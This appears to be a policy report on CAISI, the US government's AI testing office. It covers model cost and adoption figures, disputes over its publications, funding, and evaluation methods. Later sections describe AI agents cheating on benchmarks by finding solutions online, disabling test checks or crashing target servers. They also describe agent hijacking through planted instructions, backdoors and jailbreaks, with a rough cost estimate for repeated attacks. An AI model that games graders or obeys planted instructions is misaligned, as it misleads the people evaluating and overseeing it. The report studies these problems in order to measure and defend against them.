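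Counting only the tasks that both models solve keeps a model from looking cheap just because its failed attempts end early, but it also ignores the money spent on failures. Suppose model A costs 20 cents per attempt and solves 80% of tasks, while model B costs 15 cents and solves 40%. B looks 25% cheaper on the tasks both solve, but a customer who pays for every attempt spends 25 cents per solved task with A and 37.5 cents with B.

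This affects the total cost more than the ranking of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, whose success rates were within 7 percentage points of each other on all seven benchmarks. On the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, each model solved about a third of the challenges, so the comparison leaves out at least two-thirds of them. Failed agent runs can be the most expensive because they may continue until the budget runs out.

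### What a download count shows

NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. The starting figure was low because DeepSeek released R1 that month. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had risen 135%, according to CryptoRank, but Qwen models are downloaded much more. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026 alone, more than DeepSeek's total of 128 million by January.

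CAISI's other published figure is for Kimi K2 Thinking, which users downloaded 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss in each model's first month. CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking had not been widely adopted. The gpt-oss comparison is unfair to Kimi, because far more people can run a small model than a large one. Lambert and Brand put both gpt-oss models in smaller size classes than Kimi K2 Thinking, and they estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

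R1 is a fairer comparison on size, but its release was exceptional. Among models with at least 250 billion parameters, Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads stayed close to those of the tenth most downloaded model. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, had more than nine times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model after 90 days, so K2 Thinking's weak start was a poor guide to how widely Moonshot AI's later models would be downloaded.

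Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, so their figures can overstate or understate use. An automated test system that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year without adding any users, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds only one download. The figures also exclude downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

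Use of a hosted model can grow with almost no rise in downloads. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter, with no comparable rise on Hugging Face. Usage counts can also miss derived models. The Decoder reported that the coding tool Cursor had built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, so Cursor's customers may be using Chinese technology without choosing it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that no central source covers all the places where people run open models.

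### How widely people use Chinese models in 2026

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones had 723 million. The Chinese lead depends partly on which models are counted. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, according to The Decoder.

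New derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads because someone has to put work into adapting a model. By February 2026, 70% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted were built on Chinese models.

Chinese models have had over 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February 2026, and at times 46%, up from an average of 11% the year before, The Decoder reported. Chinese models' share among American companies on OpenRouter was about 60% in July, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). These figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter attracts independent developers and startups that care about cost, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Its users also switch quickly. When two developers, including the American company Nvidia, offered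 free models, total traffic rose by about 150% in a week.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers for language models that the researchers had used and not merely mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and the same share used OpenAI's GPT family. Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight use, or about 27% of the papers. Use of Chinese models depended heavily on where the researchers worked. After adjustment for other factors, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37% of papers with a Chinese institution and 9% of papers with no visible link to China.

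RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* estimated that American models received about 93% of visits to language-model websites worldwide in August 2025. That estimate is more than a year old, but a lead that large is unlikely to have vanished. Chinese models are common in software that developers build, especially when cost matters, but much less common among people who use chatbots in a browser.

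### Why a security agency looks at prices

Lutnick's list covers foreign adoption and international competition but not prices, which affect both. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights speed up adoption, adoption leads to further development, and the improved models attract more users. Developers had already built over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen.

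If a model is easy to hijack, the damage depends on how many agents run on it and what those agents can access. Download counts are a poor guide to this because they don't distinguish an agent that reads a company's email from a program that sorts product reviews.

Price also directly affects misuse, because attackers can retry. Suppose an attack uses all of the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allowed per attempt on its simulated network, with 97 million cached, 2 million new and 1 million output. It would cost about $8 at the V4 Pro prices that CAISI used. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten could then expect to pay about $80 per success, if nobody noticed the failures.

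A government office that compares prices is open to the objection that it is advertising for its own country's companies. In 2025 CAISI disclaimed any endorsement and warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk, but Lutnick used the report to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's next cost comparison favoured DeepSeek, and CAISI published it, which counts against the suspicion that it picks its results to suit him.

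CAISI has published no cost comparison since then. Its GLM-5.2 report covers neither cost nor adoption, and CAISI's last published adoption figure is from December 2025, before most of the growth on OpenRouter.

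## Who decides what CAISI may publish?

No public rule sets out what CAISI may publish. The NIST director and the Commerce Secretary can overrule its staff, and the president can overrule both. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop releasing its model evaluations. CAISI has released three more since then, all of Chinese models. Much of what outsiders know about the episode comes from unnamed sources, and some often-repeated claims don't match the list of what CAISI published.

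| Date in 2026 | Event | How outsiders know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Collin Burns loses the directorship after four days and Chris Fall replaces him | The change is public; the reasons come from press reports |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
| 9 June | The Journal reports the halt | Unnamed sources |
| June | The government restricts Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then relents | The restrictions are public; CAISI's part comes from press reports |
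| 17 July | CAISI publishes its GLM-5.2 report | Published report |
| 20 July | Fall resigns | Commerce Department confirmation |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their Kimi K3 study | Published report |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its GLM-5.3 report | Published report |
| By 16 October | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Published guidance under the new name |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that CAISI staff answer informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

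### Three directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job four days after starting it. Transformer reported that the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. According to Gizmodo, the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year because it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The designation makes Transformer's explanation plausible, but no official seems to have confirmed it. Early reports were unsure about the outcome. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) corrected an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI.

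Fall took over the same month and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary, while Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason for his departure. But Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both men (Khanna, 2026). The evidence that it ousted Burns is much stronger than the evidence that it ousted Fall.

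Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, also became CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but nearly 16 weeks later the job was still open. The vacancy matters for publication because a permanent director would be the obvious person to argue with the White House over a report, while Raman also has all of NIST to run.

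### What Executive Order 14409 says

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention CAISI or forbid publication. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

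The same three agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, an idea the administration was considering in May.

The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials the three agencies must consult. CAISI had been testing unreleased models since the Biden administration, so the order gave other agencies work that overlapped with its own, and some officials complained to the Journal about this, according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo also reported that the Journal saw the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. The Congressional Research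 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which may be why security agencies got the lead.

Two provisions limit what the public will learn. The benchmarking process is classified, and developers can require nondisclosure when they give access. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read this as giving the NSA's director the power to decide when to share. The text reads more naturally as giving the director the power to decide which models are covered, and leaving sharing to all three agencies.

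Neither provision has much to do with CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models. CAISI downloads those models without the developer's help, so it has no nondisclosure agreement to respect, and its published cyber scores come from unclassified tests. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own.

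### What did the halt cover?

The Journal's 9 June story is the main source for the halt. According to Gizmodo's summary, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration implemented the order. They acted amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

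CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports before the 60 days ended on 1 August, so the halt can't have been a complete ban throughout the order's implementation. Officials may have meant it only for reports on American models, or they may have meant it for every model and then relaxed it by mid-July.

The second explanation fits better. All the evaluations in CAISI's 2025 and 2026 series had been of Chinese models, so a halt that spared them would have stopped very little, unless CAISI was about to start publishing on American ones. Budd (2026) also thought the halt threatened the work on China, and his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios cited the DeepSeek reports as examples of what the country would lose. CAISI published the GLM-5.2 report three weeks later. Nobody has shown that the letter led to its publication, and no official has explained whether the report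 needed clearance.

CAISI dated that report 8 July but included Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it nine days later. Either a White House review or ordinary late checking would explain the delay.

The contents of the reports don't fit a strict secrecy rule either. The GLM-5.2 report gave cyber scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by name, measured with the providers' filters off. If the halt was meant to protect any information, it would probably have covered those scores. Six days later, in the text of their Kimi K3 study, UK AISI and CAISI gave only averages for the strongest American models. That could reflect new caution in Washington, a British preference or a request from the developers.

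Khanna made a different complaint on 13 August. He wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test future models for them. But scores for propaganda and censorship were already missing from the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May, more than five weeks before the reported halt, so the halt can't be why CAISI first left them out. In a letter that quotes the Kimi K3 study, Khanna also asked why the government had blocked CAISI's assessments. He wanted a reply by 1 September, and none seems to have become public.

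CAISI published the GLM-5.3 evaluation in September, and in October it issued guidance on control incidents with the NSA and CISA, which the National Law Review describes. Another NIST report, covered in Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, followed in early November and concerned a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) was therefore too broad when it said in November that the office "has stopped publishing its research".

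Some results now reach the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October that Scale AI had released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, and results from its own tests of roughly 30 frontier models. A company could publish those results even if the White House was controlling CAISI's own reports.

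CAISI did not publish more slowly after June. It published three evaluations of Chinese models in the seven months from the end of September 2025 to the start of May 2026, and three more in the two months from mid-July to mid-September. It had published no others by early December, but that 11-week gap is shorter than the 20 weeks between the Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro reports. The reports did become narrower, with none of the last three covering censorship, cost or adoption. CAISI already kept most of its work private, so the halt threatened only a small part of its programme.

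### Mythos and Fable

The June dispute over Anthropic's models shows what can happen when the government has a technical office but doesn't rely on it. Anthropic first limited Mythos to a small group of organisations looking for security flaws, then released a public version, Fable 5, with more safeguards. Within days, the government restricted access. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, and said the administration had weakened trust in its oversight by gutting agencies and being open to outside interests.

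The government imposed the restrictions because of a jailbreak. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic complied within hours but publicly disputed the jailbreak's severity. David Sacks said the company had declined to fix the problem on the government's terms. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations. Four days later the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

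An evaluator can test how severe a jailbreak is by measuring how often it works, how much skill it takes, and whether it gives an attacker anything that other models don't. CAISI apparently had its own results, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a contest between people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence, although his department formally made the decision.

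Transformer's account of that contest relies partly on other outlets' reporting, and no official record confirms who persuaded whom. But the public had to choose between the accounts of the jailbreak given by Anthropic and by an official defending the restrictions. After Anthropic's fix, CAISI could have helped settle the matter with a short statement that did not describe the attack.

### A new name and an informal line to the White House

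The new name, in use by mid-October, includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has a role too. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that these appointments cast model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy, and that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

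The claim about CAISI's own position is less certain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions. Their account fits the earlier report that three senior CAISI officials were to move there, but it doesn't establish whether the White House now approves CAISI's reports or only wants to hear results sooner.

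A testing office can be close to the head of government and still publish its findings. Transformer notes that Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director. UK AISI still publishes results on named American models and, in Transformer's view, has more influence within its own government than CAISI has in Washington. An informal arrangement is riskier in one respect, because if a White House official asks in conversation for a change to a report, there may be no record for Congress to request.

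### Money and staff

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for CAISI. In 2026 the office also has $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan provides a third of CAISI's 2026 budget, which will shrink when the loan runs out unless Congress replaces the money.

UK AISI's appropriation is eight times CAISI's, or almost six times CAISI's money if the loan is counted. UK AISI has a little over three times the staff, so it would have up to twice as much money per person, which could pay for more computing time and longer tests.

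CAISI's staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. But the office has lost people, and the censorship scores may be missing because a small team under pressure dropped the slower parts of its reports. Political interference is another possible explanation, and the public evidence doesn't rule out either.

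### Bills that would put CAISI into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest proposal. The House Science Committee debated and amended it in the last week of June 2026. It would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. According to Transformer, lawmakers had wanted to go further, but a procedural rule blocked their amendments. The increase would double CAISI's annual appropriation, but $20 million is only a third more than CAISI has in 2026 with the loan.

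The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department mainly promotes economic growth, and that goal can conflict with safety testing. Energy already has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving there might give CAISI better facilities, but would probably also bring more secrecy.

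The draft Great American AI Act, written by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, slightly more than UK AISI's budget. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. Most Democrats objected that the draft would override too many state AI laws, which left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

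Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now revising it and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws and would expand developers' duties to report safety incidents. Neither change concerns CAISI's status.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December, and bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, after winning at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, so a new bill on CAISI could find support, though Trump could veto it.

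A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI or rewrite its mission in a press release, but it wouldn't necessarily protect its ability to publish. Transformer's account of the AI Security and Innovation Act mentions no duty to publish, and the president would still direct the department. A stronger bill could require CAISI to release an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a deadline, and to tell Congress whenever an official outside the office delays or changes one.

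### What would secrecy protect?

There is a good case for secrecy when a report would describe a working attack or an unfixed weakness, such as the one in ChatGPT Agent. The texts that hijack agents most effectively should also stay private, as should any test that contains secret weapons data. Publishing PortBench's tasks would ruin it as a held-out benchmark.

The case is weaker for scores. A report that ranks open-weight models by cyber skill could help a criminal choose one, but a criminal can also compare them by testing them. Ten attempts on a simulated network with each of five models would cost around $400 at roughly $8 an attempt, the cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A published score therefore saves an attacker a few hundred dollars and some time, but it saves far more for a hospital or small company that has no security team to run such tests.

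Whether CAISI should publish results on American models is harder to judge. A foreign intelligence service could use a high score to decide whose weights are worth stealing, and developers may share less if they expect CAISI to publish what it learns. But developers already publish much of this information themselves, and CAISI's British partner, UK AISI, announced that OpenAI's two Astra models had solved its hardest simulated network. CAISI can't keep such facts secret while UK AISI publishes them.

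Budd gave mainly economic reasons for publication. He argued that open findings help later researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also accepted much of the administration's concern. He praised the NSA's expertise, warned about foreign theft of American technology, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". He proposed that CAISI and the NSA work together, which would allow classified testing to continue alongside public reports.

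Publication also lets outsiders find CAISI's mistakes. They could spot the unexplained change in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score only because both reports were public. They could also object to CAISI's choice of tests, its one-sided use of filters and its reference models for cost comparisons. Officials who read a classified report get the numbers without that criticism.

A week before news of the halt, OpenAI asked the government to strengthen CAISI. Companies that submit to testing benefit from a respected public tester because its approval is worth more to them than approval from an evaluator they pay. Logan Koepke, of the civil-rights group Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if the largest developers are told to set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. One role would be to publish results that the companies can't edit.

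### Did politics change the findings?

When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Lutnick presented it as a comparison between American and "adversary AI". The word reflects the mandate he had given CAISI in June, before it ran those tests. The choices of which country's models to examine and which government's propaganda to look for were political.

Politics also affected the presentation. NIST opened its announcement by saying that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The cost claim relied on one pair of models. But the announcement also greatly understated the American lead in cyber, which a propagandist would be unlikely to do, so some of the faults look like the result of haste.

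The measurements are better supported. Other testers got similar results when they looked at R1's weakness to jailbreaks and at how far GLM-5.2 lagged in cyber capabilities. CAISI has also published results that don't suit Lutnick's argument, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks. Some of its choices still favoured American models. For example, it left their filters on in the safeguard tests, though it disclosed this.

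The Kimi K3 study is more restrained. It describes its results as preliminary, explains how the simulated network differs from a real one, and does not quote Lutnick, who praised American leadership in a separate social media post.

Officials who control publication could bias the record without changing any numbers. Suppose Chinese models are really six months behind, and CAISI's estimates are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of two months. If officials released only the estimates above six months, the published average would be about 7.6 months (6 + 2 × 0.8). The GLM-5.2 report put the lag at six months, after an estimate of eight for V4 Pro, which suggests that officials weren't filtering so crudely in July. If CAISI announced each evaluation of a Chinese model at the start, as medical researchers do when they register trials, readers could see when a report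 was missing.

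## Which evaluation research does this agenda call for?

To carry out the tasks that Lutnick and the White House gave it, CAISI needs research on how to compare models fairly, keep tests valid, measure the security of agents, connect scores to real attacks, and test with partners when some of the material is secret. CAISI and the rest of NIST have published most on comparison and validity, and least on connecting scores to real attacks.

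CAISI describes its own priorities more broadly. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), in March it was focusing on spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and helping to deploy American AI securely and protect it from adversaries. Each goal depends on measurements that are hard to make. Tracking competition with China, for example, requires scores that are comparable between American and Chinese models.

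### Comparing models fairly

In January 2026, CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI took comments until 31 March and expects to write guides to other kinds of evaluation later.

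The US, Britain, Japan, the European Union and six other members of an international network of government testing bodies built on the draft in July. Their guide for third-party evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), advises evaluators to:

- define the skill they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and measure its components separately
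- read some of the benchmark's questions to check that they test that skill
- choose a suitable difficulty, since a test that every leading model has nearly mastered can't separate them
- check automatic marking against human judgement on a sample of answers
- record each change they make to prompts or scoring rules, and its effect

The three mathematics contests in CAISI's 2026 reports fail the advice on difficulty.

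The network's advice on prompts and settings is harder for CAISI to follow. The network wants evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way, but says that how far they should standardise the conditions in which models produce those answers depends on the purpose. CAISI has two purposes that need different conditions. A shared scaffold and token budget suits a comparison between countries, but to find out how dangerous a model could be, testers need to give it the prompts and tools that work best for it, which the network calls capability elicitation.

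Nobody has settled how much effort testers should spend on eliciting each model's best performance, and the network treats the use of less compute-intensive versions of a test as an open question. Reporting scores at several token budgets would help. Suppose model A scores 40% with 500,000 tokens per task and 42% with 5 million, while model B goes from 35% to 60%. A report that used only the smaller budget would rank A as more capable, although B would be more useful to an attacker who could use 5 million tokens per task.

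### Why ten runs of one question are not ten questions

Evaluators often run each question several times, because a model may answer it correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Extra runs make the score more precise, but much less so than the same number of new questions would. NIST's *New Report* introduces the statistics in NIST AI 800-3, the February 2026 publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

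Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly. If the evaluator draws *n* questions from a large pool and runs each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

variance = B/n + W/(nK)

*B* is the variance of pᵢ across questions. It is large when some questions are easy for a model and others are nearly impossible. *W* is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how inconsistent the model is across runs of the same question. Running each question more times shrinks only the term that contains *W*.

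Take a model that has a 95% chance on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, for an average of 70%. Then *B* is 0.0625 and *W* is 0.1475, which gives these standard errors:

| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

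An evaluator who treated 1,000 answers to 100 questions as independent would report an error of 1.4 points, half the true figure, and might mistake a chance difference for a real lead. For benchmark accuracy, the *B* term drops out and the error with ten runs falls to 1.2 points. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

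The publication also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. They are closely related to item response theory, which CAISI uses for its overall scores. Tested on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, the method gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. It also showed that the difficulty labels on the science test GPQA-Diamond have little to do with how difficult the questions are for the AI models.

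Separating *B* from *W* also matters for security. A model that solves 70 of 100 tasks every time and a model that solves each task 70% of the time both score 70%. But an attacker who can try every task three times unnoticed will complete 70 tasks with the consistent model and about 97 with the inconsistent one. For a company that wants dependable automation, the consistent model may be the better choice. Researchers at Princeton University study this question and offered CAISI their findings on the reliability of agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

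### Keeping tests valid

An agent can also pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe two ways this happened in CAISI's own logs. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer, for instance by looking up a walkthrough online. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring, for instance by disabling the checks in a software test.

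CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs for the hacking benchmark Cybench and about the same share for SWE-Bench Verified. For CVE-Bench the figure was 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting a particular flaw. These figures are averages, so the effect on a single model could be much larger. If one of five equally tested models had done all the cheating on CVE-Bench, its score would have been 24 points too high.

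Reading every log by hand would take too long, so CAISI uses language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer gets a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. CAISI first had the reviewers flag cases liberally, then had people check the flagged cases. Combining several reviewers and giving them the intended solutions made the system more reliable, according to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

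False alarms are a serious problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 logs contain cheating, and the reviewers catch 90% of those but also flag 2% of the honest logs. People would have to read 226 logs to find 27 cheats. CAISI lists making such systems reliable as remaining work. A public set of logs with known cheats would help researchers compare reviewers.

CAISI has also changed its tests. Its coding evaluations now run offline, while its cyber evaluations allow agents to install software and visit approved websites. In CVE-Bench, agents may now download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but they fail if they merely crash the server. If the rules are too strict, a model without its usual tools may look less capable than it would be when used by an attacker.

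Evaluators also need to publish their settings. CAISI had been running SWE-Bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned this only by reading logs that other evaluators had posted. CAISI suggests sharing logs for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. That would answer much of the objection to PortBench.

In July 2026, NIST launched a more open kind of held-out test, called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) describes it as a "sequestered testbed", meaning that developers cannot access the test data. Outside organisations supply private datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, including some on sensitive but unclassified government data.

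AITE began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026), so they don't yet contribute to CAISI's security work. AITE's design could still help, because a cyber test written by a university and run by NIST would be harder to dismiss as one the government built to suit American models.

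### Measuring the security of agents

An agent that crashes a server to pass a test would also be a security problem if it did the same inside a company. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers this case. Published on 8 January, it asked developers, users and security researchers about the risks that come from putting a machine-learning model inside an agent:

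- attackers who hijack the agent with planted instructions or corrupt the model's training data
- developers who plant backdoors
- models that nobody has tampered with but that pursue the wrong objective or exploit loopholes in their instructions

CAISI wanted to know which defences work, how to assess a particular agent, how to limit and monitor the places where it acts, and how far its actions can be undone. It excluded comments on using agents to carry out cyberattacks.

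In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies to the request for information. CAISI's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries hold back adoption. Commenters thought established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information, and standards.

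CAISI had started work on standards before the comment period closed. In February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols for agents, and funding or conducting research on agent security and identity. CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what stops particular industries from adopting agents.

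The most detailed result so far concerns identity, or how a computer system knows which agent is acting and for whom. A NIST concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. A person should step in when the stakes are high, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of what it did. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

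These principles still need to be tested. CAISI's hijacking tests measure how the model responds to attacks, whereas the principles limit what an agent can do after it has been hijacked. If an agent obeys 30% of attacks and its access controls block 95% of the harmful actions that follow, 1.5% of attacks succeed. If another agent obeys only 4% of attacks but has no such controls, all 4% succeed. A useful test would let attackers target the whole system and adapt to its controls.

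### From a score to a real attack

Suppose a model scores 40% on a hacking benchmark. To say what that means for a hospital, an analyst needs to know who might attack the hospital, what they could do without the model, how much the model would help them, and how the hospital would respond.

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, resources and likely steps, which shows which benchmark is relevant, such as ExploitBench for attacks on out-of-date browsers. The network recommends using threat models and expert knowledge to justify a benchmark that only indirectly measures the danger. NIST's main document on misuse is an unfinished guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page invited comments on the second draft until March 2025, and CAISI was still citing that draft in January 2026.

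Human baselines show whether a score is impressive. The network says they should be statistically sound, which means testing enough people of known skill. UK AISI only estimated how long an expert would need for its simulated network attack. Timing a group of experts would show how much their times vary and how many finish.

An uplift study measures what the model adds. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, such as an internet search, then compare how many complete the task. Small studies can easily miss a real effect. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% with it, a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

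n = 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

If the model raised the success rate to 40%, about 30 people per group would be enough. The researchers must also finish before newer models make the result outdated.

None of CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models includes an uplift study. The network left such studies out of its guide and referred readers to RAND's advice on designing them. It also warned that evaluators tend to favour whatever a machine can score. That warning applies to CAISI's keyword count for jailbroken answers, which measures how relevant an answer looks. This may differ from how much the answer would help a criminal.

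NIST already tests AI with people in other areas through its ARIA programme, which combines model tests, red-teaming and field tests with human users, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reported. After the pilot, NIST was still working out how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final score. In August 2026, it published a draft of a broader method for assessing real-world effects, described in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Neither is designed to study attackers, but researchers could adapt ARIA's field tests by having real security teams defend a network against an agent.

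### Testing with partners and secret material

The international network began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has since changed its name and focused on measurement. Its July guide does not cover agent tests, red-teaming or uplift studies as separate subjects, although it says that much of its advice applies to agents. CAISI's cyber reports depend heavily on agent tests, so the guide covers only indirectly the kind of test on which CAISI most needs guidance.

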